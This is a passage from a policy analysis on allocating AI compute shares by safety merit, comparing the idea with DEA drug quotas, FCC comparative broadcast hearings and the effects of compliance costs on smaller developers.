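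The DEA's production quotas cover Schedule II drugs, including the stimulants that ran short, but not Xanax, which is in Schedule IV. The Xanax example therefore supports the view that an industry can tolerate registration and security inspections, but it doesn't show that a fixed total would be equally harmless.

A compute cap would also limit companies more tightly than the DEA's quotas do. The DEA tries to set a total that meets legitimate demand, whereas a compute cap is meant to keep developers' use below what it would otherwise be.

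### Checks, automatic cuts and past use

| | EU emission allowances | EU fishing quotas | US drug quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks conduct | An independent verifier | Each government decides | DEA inspectors |
| What a company loses by failing | 20% of its free allowances | Whatever its government decides, if anything | Its registration, and with it the whole quota |
| What sets the size of a share | Output and a benchmark | Mainly past catches | Mainly sales, stocks and expected demand |
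| Effect so far | Too early to measure | Past catches still dominate | Keeps out unregistered companies but does not reward extra care |

The conditions with real consequences involve facts that an inspector can confirm. A verifier can check whether a factory installed a more efficient motor, and a DEA inspector can compare the drugs in a vault with the records. For a compute share, the nearest equivalents are access controls, complete logs and the date of an incident report. Ranking boats by "environmental impact" is much harder, and "safety" would be as vague without a list of specific practices.

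How automatic the cut is may matter even more. If an official finds that a European factory has not done the required work, the law fixes the penalty at 20%. Under Article 17, a government must itself decide to take quota from particular boats, and it has strong reasons to avoid that conflict.

The DEA's power to revoke a registration is between the two. It is a severe penalty, but officials have to decide to use it, and closing a factory that makes much of a scarce medicine would hurt patients. An allocator would face the same difficulty with a frontier developer whose models the government depended on.

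Past use limits the effect of any of these penalties, as it does under a weighted rule. After a 20% cut, Alder would still have 40 units to Birch's 30, and Birch would have the larger share only if the cut exceeded 40%. This limit hardly matters if the aim is to make Alder fix a specific problem, since 10 units is a large loss, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to move most of the country's compute to its safest developers.

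The European penalty also doesn't accumulate, because each year's allocation starts again from the formula. If an allocator used each year's reduced share as the next year's claim, five failures in a row would cut Alder's share from 50 units to about 16. The allocator would then need a rule for restoring the claim once Alder had fixed the problem.

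## What happened when the FCC awarded broadcast licenses on merit?

For about half a century, when several companies applied for the same radio or television frequency in the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) compared them at a trial-like proceeding called a comparative hearing. It then gave a free license to the company it thought would best serve the public. The hearings stopped in 1994, after a court found that the FCC had no evidence for the criterion that decided many of them. An allocator that gave more compute to safer developers would also have to rank rivals and defend the ranking to the losers.

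### From application to appeal

In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress told a new Federal Radio Commission to license stations as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the job to the FCC and kept the phrase, which neither act defined. At first, the FCC did little to compare applicants. Petro, in *A New Trial for Solomon* (1996), cites a 1934 decision in which the commission checked only that the applicant met the basic qualifications and that its station would not cause interference.

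In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the Supreme Court required the FCC to hear and compare competing applicants for a frequency before choosing one. In March 1944, Fetzer Broadcasting had applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Ashbacker Radio, which owned a station in nearby Muskegon, then asked to move to the same frequency. The FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and scheduled a hearing for Ashbacker. The Court ruled that a later hearing was not enough, because Fetzer already had the frequency.

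A contest then went through these stages:

1. Companies applied for a permit to build a station, and the FCC identified the applications that could not all succeed without interference.
2. The FCC listed the questions for the hearing. Some concerned basic qualifications, such as whether an applicant had enough money. The last was usually which applicant would best serve the public.
3. An examiner, later called an administrative law judge, took evidence from the applicants and chose a winner.
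4. Losers could appeal to a review board and then to the commissioners themselves.
5. After that they could go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, which could send the case back to the FCC.

The D.C. Circuit also made the hearings more elaborate. In 1949 it required the commission to make findings on every non-frivolous difference between the applicants and then weigh them together. A losing applicant could therefore get a decision overturned by pointing to a difference the commission had overlooked, so applicants had good reason to raise as many as they could. According to KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), a study the FCC commissioned, requests to add issues to hearings became so common that the FCC at one time had a separate board to rule on them.

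Even a small contest took years. Two applicants wanted an FM station in Dayton, Tennessee, a town of a few thousand people. In May 1969 the FCC set their case for a hearing, and its review board decided it three and a half years later, in November 1972 (FCC, 1972).

### The 1965 criteria

The FCC developed its criteria one case at a time. In a 1971 opinion, Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit recalled that the commission had been under heavy pressure after the Second World War to explain how it would choose among applicants, because few frequencies remained. It published a list of criteria in 1965, along with two aims: the best practicable service to the public and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media.

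| Criterion | What the FCC considered | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | The applicant's other stations and newspapers | Very important, and large or nearby holdings counted against the applicant |
| Participation by owners | Whether owners would work at the station, with extra credit for living locally | Often decisive by the 1980s |
| Proposed programs | Whether they would meet a public need | Mattered only if applicants differed significantly |
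| Past broadcast record | Attention to the public's needs at earlier stations | Mattered only if unusually good or bad |
| Efficient use of the frequency | How many people the station would reach | Varied from case to case |
| Character | Fraud, crimes, dishonesty toward the FCC | Could disqualify an applicant |

Because of these aims, the commission did not want licenses to go simply to the richest applicant. A town might have room for only a few stations, and a company that already owned the local newspaper could often outbid everyone else. The commission also hoped that a published list would make its decisions more consistent and its hearings faster.

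Two commissioners objected in 1965, and both turned out to be right. Rosel Hyde predicted that applicants would "mold" their applications to the list of criteria, so the commission would have to choose between them based on trivial differences. Robert E. Lee pointed out that the winner could sell the station to someone who would have lost the hearing.

An applicant's proposed programs and past record were the criteria most closely tied to the quality of a station, but they usually didn't affect the decision because most applicants looked alike on them. So the commission weighed what applicants already owned against what they promised to do. If the leading AI developers all had similar security, a compute allocator that insisted on ranking them could likewise end up relying on smaller differences, such as who promised the largest safety team.

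### Miami and Boston

Four applicants competed for Channel 10 in Miami, and an FCC examiner recommended a local radio owner. In 1957 the commissioners chose a subsidiary of National Airlines instead. A House subcommittee discovered that Commissioner Richard Mack had taken money from a friend, a Miami lawyer who was lobbying him for the airline. Mack resigned in March 1958. The FCC later took the channel from the airline and gave it to another of the original applicants.

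Bernard Schwartz, a law professor, had been the subcommittee's chief counsel and helped expose the affair. In a 1959 article he argued that the commission changed the weight of its criteria from case to case, so that it could justify almost any winner. That same year, the economist Ronald Coase questioned the need for hearings at all. He argued that land and labor are scarce too, but they are allocated by price, without hearings to decide who deserves them. He proposed selling frequencies, and when he repeated this to the FCC, one commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke.

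In Boston, rival companies were competing for Channel 5. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1958), one of the losers had promised stock options to its future senior staff and wanted to use the contracts as evidence that owners would run the station. The FCC refused to consider the contracts. Applicants were therefore shaping their businesses to fit the FCC's criteria before it had published a list of them.

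The FCC awarded the channel to WHDH, Inc., a subsidiary of the *Boston Herald-Traveler* newspaper. It then emerged that the newspaper's publisher had lunched with the FCC's chairman while the case was pending. The commission reopened the contest while WHDH stayed on the air. The FCC's *In the Matter of WHDH, Inc* lists each applicant's background and experience among the issues for comparison. In January 1969, the commission gave the channel to a new company, Boston Broadcasters, largely because it owned no other media and its owners would help run the station. The new owners went on the air in 1972 and sold the station a decade later for $220 million.

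### Protecting the companies that already had licenses

The Boston decision alarmed other station owners. Broadcast licenses lasted only three years at the time, and rivals could apply for the frequency at each renewal. An owner that had invested millions in a station could now lose it to a newcomer that made better promises.

The commission had previously protected incumbents. In 1951 it renewed the license of WBAL, a Baltimore station, although the challenger did better on local residence, owner management and diversification. According to the White House's *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, the commission reasoned that past performance is the most reliable guide to future performance. That principle is sensible, but it can't be used to judge newcomers, who have no past performance.

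The FCC's *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970), issued to reassure station owners after the Boston case, let an incumbent win without a full comparison if it had given its community "substantial" service. Judge Wright's court struck the policy down in 1971 because every challenger was entitled to a full hearing. The commission kept looking for a way to favor incumbents, and in 1982 the court accepted a softer policy, in which a good record earned an expectation of renewal that the commission weighed against the challenger's advantages.

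In the D.C. Circuit's *Committee for Community Access* (1984), Judge Abner Mikva called one of the FCC's cases "yet another meandering effort" to devise a standard for renewals. In 1996 Congress abolished rival applications at renewal, so the commission now judges an incumbent on its own record. Cases already under way continued. In a contest over a television station in Reading, Pennsylvania, both applications dated from 1994, but a judge did not decide the case until April 2001, according to the FCC's *Reading Broadcasting, Inc* (2001).

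The commission also struggled to punish a large incumbent for misconduct. RKO General, a subsidiary of General Tire, owned stations in several big cities. In 1965 a group called Fidelity Television applied for its Los Angeles channel. The hearing examiner thought little of RKO's programs, but he also found Fidelity weak beyond the criteria it easily met, local ownership and diversification, as quoted in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. He criticized its plan to give supervisory jobs to inexperienced stockholders working part-time. The commission eventually chose RKO.

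In 1980 the commission voted to take away three of RKO's television licenses, mainly because of misconduct by its parent company and RKO's lack of candor about it. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the Boston decision. In 1982 Congress let RKO keep its New York station by moving it to New Jersey. Five years later a judge found the company unfit to hold any license, but the commission let RKO sell its stations instead of losing them without payment. When RKO sold the Los Angeles station to Disney in 1988, Fidelity received part of the price for dropping the challenge it had begun 23 years earlier.

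### A promise to work at the station

From the start, the commission preferred owners who would run their own stations, which it called "integration" of ownership and management. In a 1947 decision, it favored such an applicant only if other significant factors were equal. In 1965, it made integration important in its own right.

By the 1980s the commission was scoring it. The D.C. Circuit's *Susan M. Bechtel, Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993) sets out the formula. Each owner who would help manage the station earned

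10,000 × (ownership share) × (hours per week / 40)²

and the applicant's score was the sum for all such owners. A sole owner who promised 40 hours a week scored 10,000. One who promised 30 hours scored 5,625, and anyone who promised fewer than 20 got nothing.

A lead of 1,250 points was "clear", and no amount of local knowledge or broadcasting experience could overcome it. If a sole owner promised 40 hours, a rival sole owner had to promise at least about 37.4 for other merits to count. An owner who promised 38 hours scored 9,025, which was close enough. One who promised 37 hours scored 8,556 and would normally lose, even with decades in broadcasting against a rival who had none.

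Applicants could easily give the best answer because the numbers were promises. The commission usually accepted the hours an owner promised unless a rival produced evidence against them, so hearings turned into arguments about whether applicants were sincere and which jobs counted as management. The review board treated a community affairs director as a manager in one case, but decided in another that a director of public and community affairs was not a manager, without mentioning the first case.

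Applicants also arranged their ownership to suit the formula. The commission counted voting power and ignored investors who promised to stay out of the station's affairs. A wealthy backer could therefore supply nearly all the money while someone with no broadcasting experience held the votes and promised to work full-time. One applicant received full credit for a partner who had paid $10 for a 10% stake. In another case, the applicant was a 19-year-old University of Arizona student. In 1992 the FCC's review board sent that case back for a further hearing on who was really behind the application.

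The promises were hard to enforce, and the FCC made little effort to enforce them. One year after going on the air, a winner had to report any departure from its plan, but it faced no penalty unless it had lied in its application. After that, it no longer had to report and could sell the station to anyone the FCC considered qualified. From 1962 the FCC required owners to hold a station for three years, but it cut this to one year in 1982. It reasoned that a buyer willing to pay the market price would probably give listeners better service than an owner who wanted to leave.

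That was a reasonable argument for letting owners sell, but it was also an argument against the hearings. If sales were a better way than hearings to decide who should own a station after one year, it is hard to see why the commission should have chosen the first owner by counting hours.

### Why the court threw out the criterion

The case that ended the system began in the small town of Selbyville, Delaware, where nine applicants wanted a new FM station. Four were left when a judge chose among them in 1989, and Susan Bechtel was the only one of the four who did not promise to work at the station. She proposed to hire an experienced full-time manager instead, and her station would have reached 21% more people than the eventual winner's.

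The judge chose Anchor Broadcasting. The review board gave the station to another applicant, Galaxy Communications, after deciding that only Galaxy deserved full credit for integration. The commissioners then gave it back to Anchor. None of them considered Bechtel's argument that integration was a poor way to choose. Petro reports that the commissioners dismissed it in a footnote.

In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to answer Bechtel. The commission replied that she had to prove that integration no longer served the public, and found that she had not. The court heard the case again and ruled in December 1993 that the integration preference was arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

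The commission gave four reasons for the preference, and the judges rejected each one:

- **Incentives:** The commission said that owners had more to gain than employees from a well-run station. The judges replied that the formula counted people who had almost no money in the station.
- **Interest:** Owners on the premises would care more, according to the commission. But once promising to work there won licenses, owners who did not care would promise it too.
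- **Information:** The commission thought that owners would learn about the community from visitors and letters. The judges doubted that reading letters took 20 hours a week, and noted that the commission gave far less weight to having lived there for years.
- **Objectivity:** The commission argued that hours and shares were easier to judge than other merits. The judges found that every step toward the final score contained subjective decisions. The commission also had no data showing that it should square the hours, instead of cubing them or leaving them alone.

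The commission had used its criterion for 28 years without collecting any evidence that it worked. Bechtel repeatedly asked it to name one winner who had run a station as promised for an appreciable time, and it named none. KPMG's *Logistic Regression Models of the Broadcast License Award Process* (2000), which the FCC later commissioned, examined how race, sex and other factors had affected who won, but not whether the winners ran better stations.

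The judges also warned more broadly that if a regulator studies good companies to find the traits that make them succeed, applicants will copy or fake those traits to please the regulator, and the traits will stop predicting success. Letting officials rely on intuition instead would create "rich opportunities for graft and corruption". The judges thought these problems came from the law itself, which required the commission to choose among applicants without giving it a good way to do so.

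### Freeze, lotteries and auctions

The ruling covered only one criterion, but so many cases depended on that criterion that the commission froze all its comparative hearings in February 1994. Petro counts at least 48 stalled hearings, at least 15 new FM proceedings on hold, and at least 12 cases that courts sent back to the commission. One pending contest had lasted more than ten years, and in that time one applicant had died, another had divorced, and 13 of the original 16 had dropped out. About 80 of the frozen cases ended when the FCC suspended its limit on settlement payments for 90 days so that applicants could pay their rivals to withdraw.

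The FCC had already tried lotteries for other licenses. In 1983 it held one for low-power television that gave minority owners better odds, and from 1984 to 1989 it used lotteries to award more than 1,400 cellular telephone licenses. The cellular lotteries were much faster than hearings, but they attracted speculators who planned to sell whatever they won, and companies known as "application mills" prepared entries in bulk.

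Congress let the FCC auction non-broadcast licenses in 1993 and commercial radio and television licenses in 1997, partly to reduce the federal deficit. The FCC adopted rules for these auctions in *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998). It reports that it completed an auction of 118 broadcast permits in October 1999.

The most notorious of the frozen cases was over a station in Biltmore Forest, a small town in North Carolina. In 1998, 11 years into the dispute, the FCC decided to settle it by auction. The dispute lasted another nine years, as the FCC's *Liberty Productions, a Limited Partnership* (2007) shows.

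| Date | Event | Years since Liberty applied |
|---|---|---|
| August 1987 | Liberty Productions applies, one of 13 applicants | 0 |
| 1990 | A judge disqualifies Liberty, partly over its claim to have a site, and chooses Orion Communications | about 3 |
| 1992 | The commission confirms Orion because of its superior integration proposal | about 5 |
| March 1994 | The D.C. Circuit returns the case to the FCC | 6.5 |
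| October 1999 | Liberty wins the auction | 12.1 |
| July 2001 | The FCC issues Liberty's permit | 13.9 |
| 2003 | The D.C. Circuit rejects the losing bidders' appeal | about 16 |
| December 2007 | The FCC approves a settlement of the last objections | 20.3 |

Meanwhile Orion had started broadcasting under a temporary permit. The FCC's *Biltmore Forest, NC* (1996) transferred the temporary rights to a rival group, and the FCC's *Orion Communications, Ltd./Biltmore Forest Radio, Inc* (1998) gave them back. Orion's station finally left the air in 2002. When Liberty applied to sell its own station in January 2004, one of the 13 original applicants was still filing objections. It said that it had spent more than $400,000 on them, and it received $400,000 to stop.

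The potential profit from winning a hearing encouraged this kind of spending. The D.C. Circuit noted that an applicant might acquire a station for the cost of legal fees and some minor engineering, then sell it a year later for several million dollars. If 13 applicants with equal chances competed for a permit worth $4 million, each could reasonably spend up to about $308,000 on lawyers and engineers. If they all did, their combined spending would equal the permit's entire value.

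Criticism had grown steadily by then. Robert Anthony, a law professor, argued in 1971 for simpler and more rational proceedings. In 1998 the economist Thomas Hazlett called the hearings "socially wasteful and politically charged" and asked why the government had taken 67 years to start auctioning licenses. He argued that politicians had benefited from controlling who received them.

The FCC still uses points to choose between applicants for noncommercial stations, such as those run by schools and churches. In 2010 it described this process as a simplified "paper hearing", in which it generally gave each applicant the points it claimed and used tie-breakers if necessary. The FCC now sells commercial licenses instead of awarding them on merit, but all commercial broadcasters must still serve the public interest, as a 2026 FCC notice reminded them.

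### Lessons for compute shares

An allocator should expect developers to go to court at least as readily as broadcasters did. The hypothetical developer that would lose $477 million from a 10% compute cut could sensibly spend $10 million on a lawsuit with a 2.1% chance of reversing the cut. Delay would do more damage than in radio, because a frequency is as good after ten years as at the start, while a case as slow as the one in Dayton, Tennessee, would use up most of a chip's four-year working life.

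Ranking developers against each other would also lead to more lawsuits. Under the weighted rule, Birch's score affects Alder's share, so Alder would have a reason to challenge Birch's score as well as its own. With three developers, there are nine possible disputes over scores instead of three. Granting safety bonuses from a reserve would avoid many of these disputes.

The failure of the integration criterion is a warning against rewarding plans. A developer that promised to hire 200 safety researchers could earn extra compute in January and reassign them in March. An allocator should reward practices that already exist, check them during the year, and reduce the next share if they lapse. An owner who worked at a station only to win its license probably contributed little, so the allocator should also prefer practices, such as security controls, that still work when a developer adopts them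 only for the reward.

Developers might also copy the broadcasters' corporate structures. A company with poor security could set up a small, well-protected subsidiary to apply for compute, then move the trained model to the parent company's less secure network. The allocator would have to inspect the whole corporate group and anyone else who received the model.

Even if the law banned reselling compute, a careless developer could acquire a careful developer's share by buying the company. When a broadcaster sold its station, the law forbade the FCC to consider whether someone other than the buyer would make a better owner. A compute law should require a new inspection after any change of control.

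The *Bechtel* ruling suggests that an allocator should also collect evidence that its conditions work. This would be difficult if it relied on real thefts, since five developers might suffer only a few in a decade. The allocator could learn faster by having testers who don't know the developers' security scores try to break into each one every year. If developers with high scores were no harder to break into than those with low scores, the allocator would need to change the scoring.

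Established developers would probably gain from a merit system, as established broadcasters did. They would have track records to point to, and officials would hesitate to idle data centers that had cost billions. The RKO case shows how long a company can resist losing everything. The FCC could not take back a tenth of a frequency, but a compute allocator could cut part of a developer's share.

### Why compute might be easier

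This ability to divide compute is the biggest difference between the two cases. Most applicants for a frequency had to be turned away, while several developers can share a national compute allowance. If an allocator wrongly cut Alder's share by 5 units this year, it could add 5 next year. The late units would be worth somewhat less, but Alder would not have to wait 14 years for a final decision.

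There would also be far fewer applicants, since only about five developers train frontier models, whereas thirteen companies competed for a single small-town station. Many would-be broadcasters formed partnerships for one contest, so the commission had no record by which to judge them and little chance to punish them afterwards. Frontier developers would apply every year, which would give the allocator both. However, a handful of wealthy companies would get to know the officials well, which could lead to private lobbying like the lunches in the Boston case.

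Some safety practices are also easier to judge than radio programs. People reasonably disagree about what makes a good program, and the First Amendment limits how far officials may prefer one program to another. Whether a test team copied a model's weights is a matter of fact. But the FCC also thought it had chosen an objective measure. Although hours of work were easy to count, it was hard to decide who was an owner, what counted as management and whether the promise was sincere. An allocator would face similar disputes over what counted as a safety researcher or a serious incident.

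An auction limited to developers that meet a minimum standard would avoid ranking them, but not arguments over who qualifies. The Biltmore Forest auction ended in October 1999, but the commission took until May 2001 to decide that Liberty was eligible for the permit it had won, reversing the judge who had disqualified it 11 years earlier. Checking only the winner after the sale saves work when there are 13 bidders. With about five developers, an allocator could inspect them all first and admit only those that passed.

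## Would compliance costs shut out smaller developers?

Much of the cost of preparing for a safety inspection is the same for a large developer as for a small one. A company has to write the safety framework, keep the logs, deal with evaluators and guard the model weights whether it trains one model a year or ten. If this work costs $30 million a year, that is 0.3% of a $10 billion compute budget but 30% of a $100 million one.

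A company that paid the $30 million compliance cost out of its compute budget would slow its research by 0.15% if the budget were $10 billion and by 16% if it were $100 million. These figures use Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

A safety bonus could widen the gap between larger and smaller developers. Suppose reaching RAND's security level 4 costs an extra $30 million a year and earns a developer 10% more compute. The larger company would gain compute worth $1 billion and the smaller one only $10 million, so it would make sense for the smaller one to turn the bonus down. If compute is worth what it costs, the bonus exceeds the cost of the added security only for developers that spend more than $300 million a year on compute.

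### What the estimates cover

The $30 million figure is invented. The most detailed real estimate is far lower, and it comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published during the final negotiations over the Act, estimated what the toughest proposed draft, the European Parliament's Article 28b, would cost the developer of a general-purpose model.

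| Training compute (FLOP) | Total investment in the model | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Compliance as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

Internal evaluation takes five extra people working full-time for three months, with a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. From the smallest model to the largest, investment rises 33-fold while compliance costs rise 72%. Because much of the cost is fixed, compliance takes a larger share of investment for smaller models, though that share is small even for the smallest model in the table.

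The percentages depend heavily on the total costs the group assumed. It counted the full price of buying the chips and assumed that every developer had staff costs of about €41 million, half of OpenAI's in 2022. A startup would more likely rent its chips. Based on the Institute for Progress's hardware and electricity costs, using the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $75 million. With the same staff costs, and treating euros and dollars as equal, compliance would be about 1.2% of the total instead of 0.07%.

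The Future Society's estimate also omits most of what an allocator would ask for. It leaves out the cost of protecting model weights, and it predates the EU's code of practice. Fifty security engineers at €200,000 each, the lowest salary in the estimate, would cost €10 million a year, about seven times the estimate's total for the largest model.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which studies how companies might sidestep the EU Act, cites higher estimates of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and up to 17% in added development costs. A €400,000 cost is 17% of a development budget of about €2.4 million, so these figures describe modest AI products much better than frontier models. The paper uses them to explain why companies would be tempted to get around the law, and high estimates suit that argument.

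*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) states that the burden of compliance is especially heavy for small firms and individual developers, who often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act. This claim is plausible, but the study assesses software that helps companies comply and does not measure the burden.

Estimates of what frontier developers will pay to comply with the American state laws are harder to find. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. Official estimates of compliance costs for other technology rules may be too low. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, published by AEI, a free-market think tank, examines a California privacy rule that requires risk assessments. The official estimate was 120 hours of work in the first year, while Claude and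 Grok, prompted to act as company compliance officers, estimated 400 to 580. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but the gap shows how much plausible estimates can vary.

Compliance costs may also fall. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. That would help small developers much more with paperwork and testing than with physical security or vetting staff.

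### Small firms under Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on what happens after such a law takes effect comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that regulators began enforcing in May 2018. It applied to companies of every size that handled Europeans' personal data.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. In their economic model of the app market, the law reduced both total app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

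The law kept out future successes at nearly the same rate as failures. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, reports that the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%, compared with 47% for all new apps. If 100 new apps used to include 10 successes, the 53 that still arrived included fewer than 6.

The study's estimate of the loss to consumers comes from a model and leaves out the value of privacy, although the remaining apps did become less intrusive. Its comparisons over time can also reflect other changes in the app store during those years. The app market is very unlike frontier AI, since one person can write an app in a few weeks. The closest equivalent to app developers would be the small companies that build products on other firms' models. ControlAI would require those companies to hold application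 licenses.

The second study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the suppliers of web technology, such as advertising and audience measurement, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. According to MediaPost's *Fruit of GDPR*, advertising suppliers fell 24.3%, from 4.35 to 3.29 per site, and hosting suppliers fell 9.7%.

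The market also became more concentrated, by 17% according to an earlier version of the research (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020). Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data, and from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. Visitors' answers to consent requests did not explain the increase, which suggests that the websites themselves were dropping smaller suppliers. In a talk on the research, Johnson and colleagues said this might happen because large suppliers have more resources for compliance, and because websites may prefer them for their better products.

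The published version of *Privacy and Market Concentration* finds that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers, the category that regulators scrutinized most.

Frontier developers under a cap would resemble those advertising suppliers, because an allocator would inspect them every year. Their customers may also react the same way. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would worry that the smaller one might lose its compute after a failed inspection, and could choose the larger one even if both had passed.

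### Three barriers to entry

People who think compliance costs hardly matter at the frontier point to the price of training. A study by the research group Epoch AI, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organizations. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier version of the California bill, similarly argued that a single training run at the bill's compute threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, which early-stage startups cannot afford.

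Whether this is right depends on how much compute an entrant needs. Suppose a useful training run takes *q* units of compute, each unit costs *c*, and compliance costs *F*. An entrant with money *M* and a share of *s* units can train the model only if

*M* ≥ *c* × *q* + *F* and *s* ≥ *q*

If *M* is less than *c* × *q*, the entrant could not have afforded the run even without any rules. If *s* is less than *q*, the cap excludes it however rich it is. Compliance decides the matter only for an entrant with a large enough share whose money falls between *c* × *q* and *c* × *q* + *F*. At $75 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, and with compliance costs of $1 million (near The Future Society's estimate) and $30 million, the numbers are:

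| Size of run | Cost of the run | Compliance at $1 million | Compliance at $30 million | Entrants that a $30 million cost excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $7.5 million | 13% | 400% | Those with $7.5–37.5 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $75 million | 1.3% | 40% | Those with $75–105 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $750 million | 0.13% | 4% | Those with $750–780 million |

A $30 million compliance cost would probably shut out few developers at the frontier, because few investors would put up $750 million and refuse another $30 million. But for a developer that spends $7.5 million on training, the same obligation would cost four times as much as the training.

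The cap can be a much higher barrier than compliance costs. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 63,000 H100s a year at half their peak speed. If the national allowance were 5 million H100s, an entrant would need 1.3% of it for that run. The investors Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments, failed attempts and data work. If the same were true of compute, the entrant could need almost 13% of the national allowance. If shares were based on past use, it would initially get none.

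A cap can also make compliance easier to afford, because it raises the value of compute above its cost. If a developer gains *m* dollars of surplus for each dollar it spends on compute, it will pay for compliance as long as *m* times its compute budget exceeds the compliance cost, *F*. If compliance costs $30 million, a developer needs a compute budget of $300 million when the surplus is 10%, but only $60 million when a tight cap raises the surplus to 50%. An auction would remove much of this advantage, because developers would bid up the price of shares to reflect the surplus.

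### Where to draw a size line

Most American legal texts protect small firms with a size threshold. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid those duties by working through a small subsidiary. Frontier developers below the threshold must still publish a transparency report with each new model, according to ZwillGen.

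With a sharp cutoff, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would take on the whole $30 million compliance cost at once, or 6% of its revenue. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar, it would need another $150 million in sales to return to its earlier profit. Phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion in revenue would make the cost increase more gradual.

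In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) prefer thresholds based on revenue. Their employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups and would profit from generous exemptions, but their objections to other measures are worth taking seriously. One is that training cost is hard to define, because several companies may each do part of a model's training. They calculate that the final training run of one DeepSeek model, built by adjusting an open Meta model, probably cost under $1,000, while the research behind it at both companies would come to nearly $1 billion. A law with a $100 million cost threshold would have to specify which figure counted.

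A $5 million revenue cutoff, as in a Colorado proposal, would cover many startups, while a $100 billion cutoff, as in a Texas proposal, could exempt a frontier developer that had no other large business.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers as a whole instead of individual models, and suggest a trigger of $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. They count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. A spending trigger would keep startups outside the law, let regulators concentrate on the companies that matter most, and reduce pressure toward a concentrated market.

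One argument against model thresholds is that training compute is hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute that generated synthetic training data, or a run that crashed and restarted. Developers could use the ambiguity to keep a model just under the threshold. A law based on these thresholds would also fail to cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

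The argument is even stronger for compute shares. An allocator already has to meter each developer's total compute, including experiments and failed runs, and the share already belongs to the developer. It could therefore define a large developer as one that uses more than, say, 1% of the national allowance. This threshold would move with the cap, whereas officials have to revise a fixed one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that a state department must advise California's legislature every year on updating SB 53's definitions. New York lets its regulators shape the rules directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

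### Is 10²⁵ FLOP too low?

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP shows how quickly a fixed number becomes outdated. In December 2023, The Future Society counted two private-sector models above it. The leading models now use about 100 times that much compute.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to Anthropic's draft bill mainly because compliance costs could shut out smaller developers. In October he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

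He has a point if compute is the only test, since a run of that size costs only about $7.5 million. But Anthropic (2026), the framework behind the bill, would also require a developer to have $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year before the rules applied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, this test captures a small number of companies. If the bill keeps it, a startup with $50 million in revenue would be exempt whatever it trains.

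The concern that the rules would eventually cover smaller developers is harder to answer. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but the industry is growing much faster than that, so more companies will cross it each year. Anthropic also proposes that an agency review the criteria at least annually, so much of the dispute is about whether to trust the agency to raise the threshold in time. Appenzeller and Perault do not. They point to a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models had more than that.

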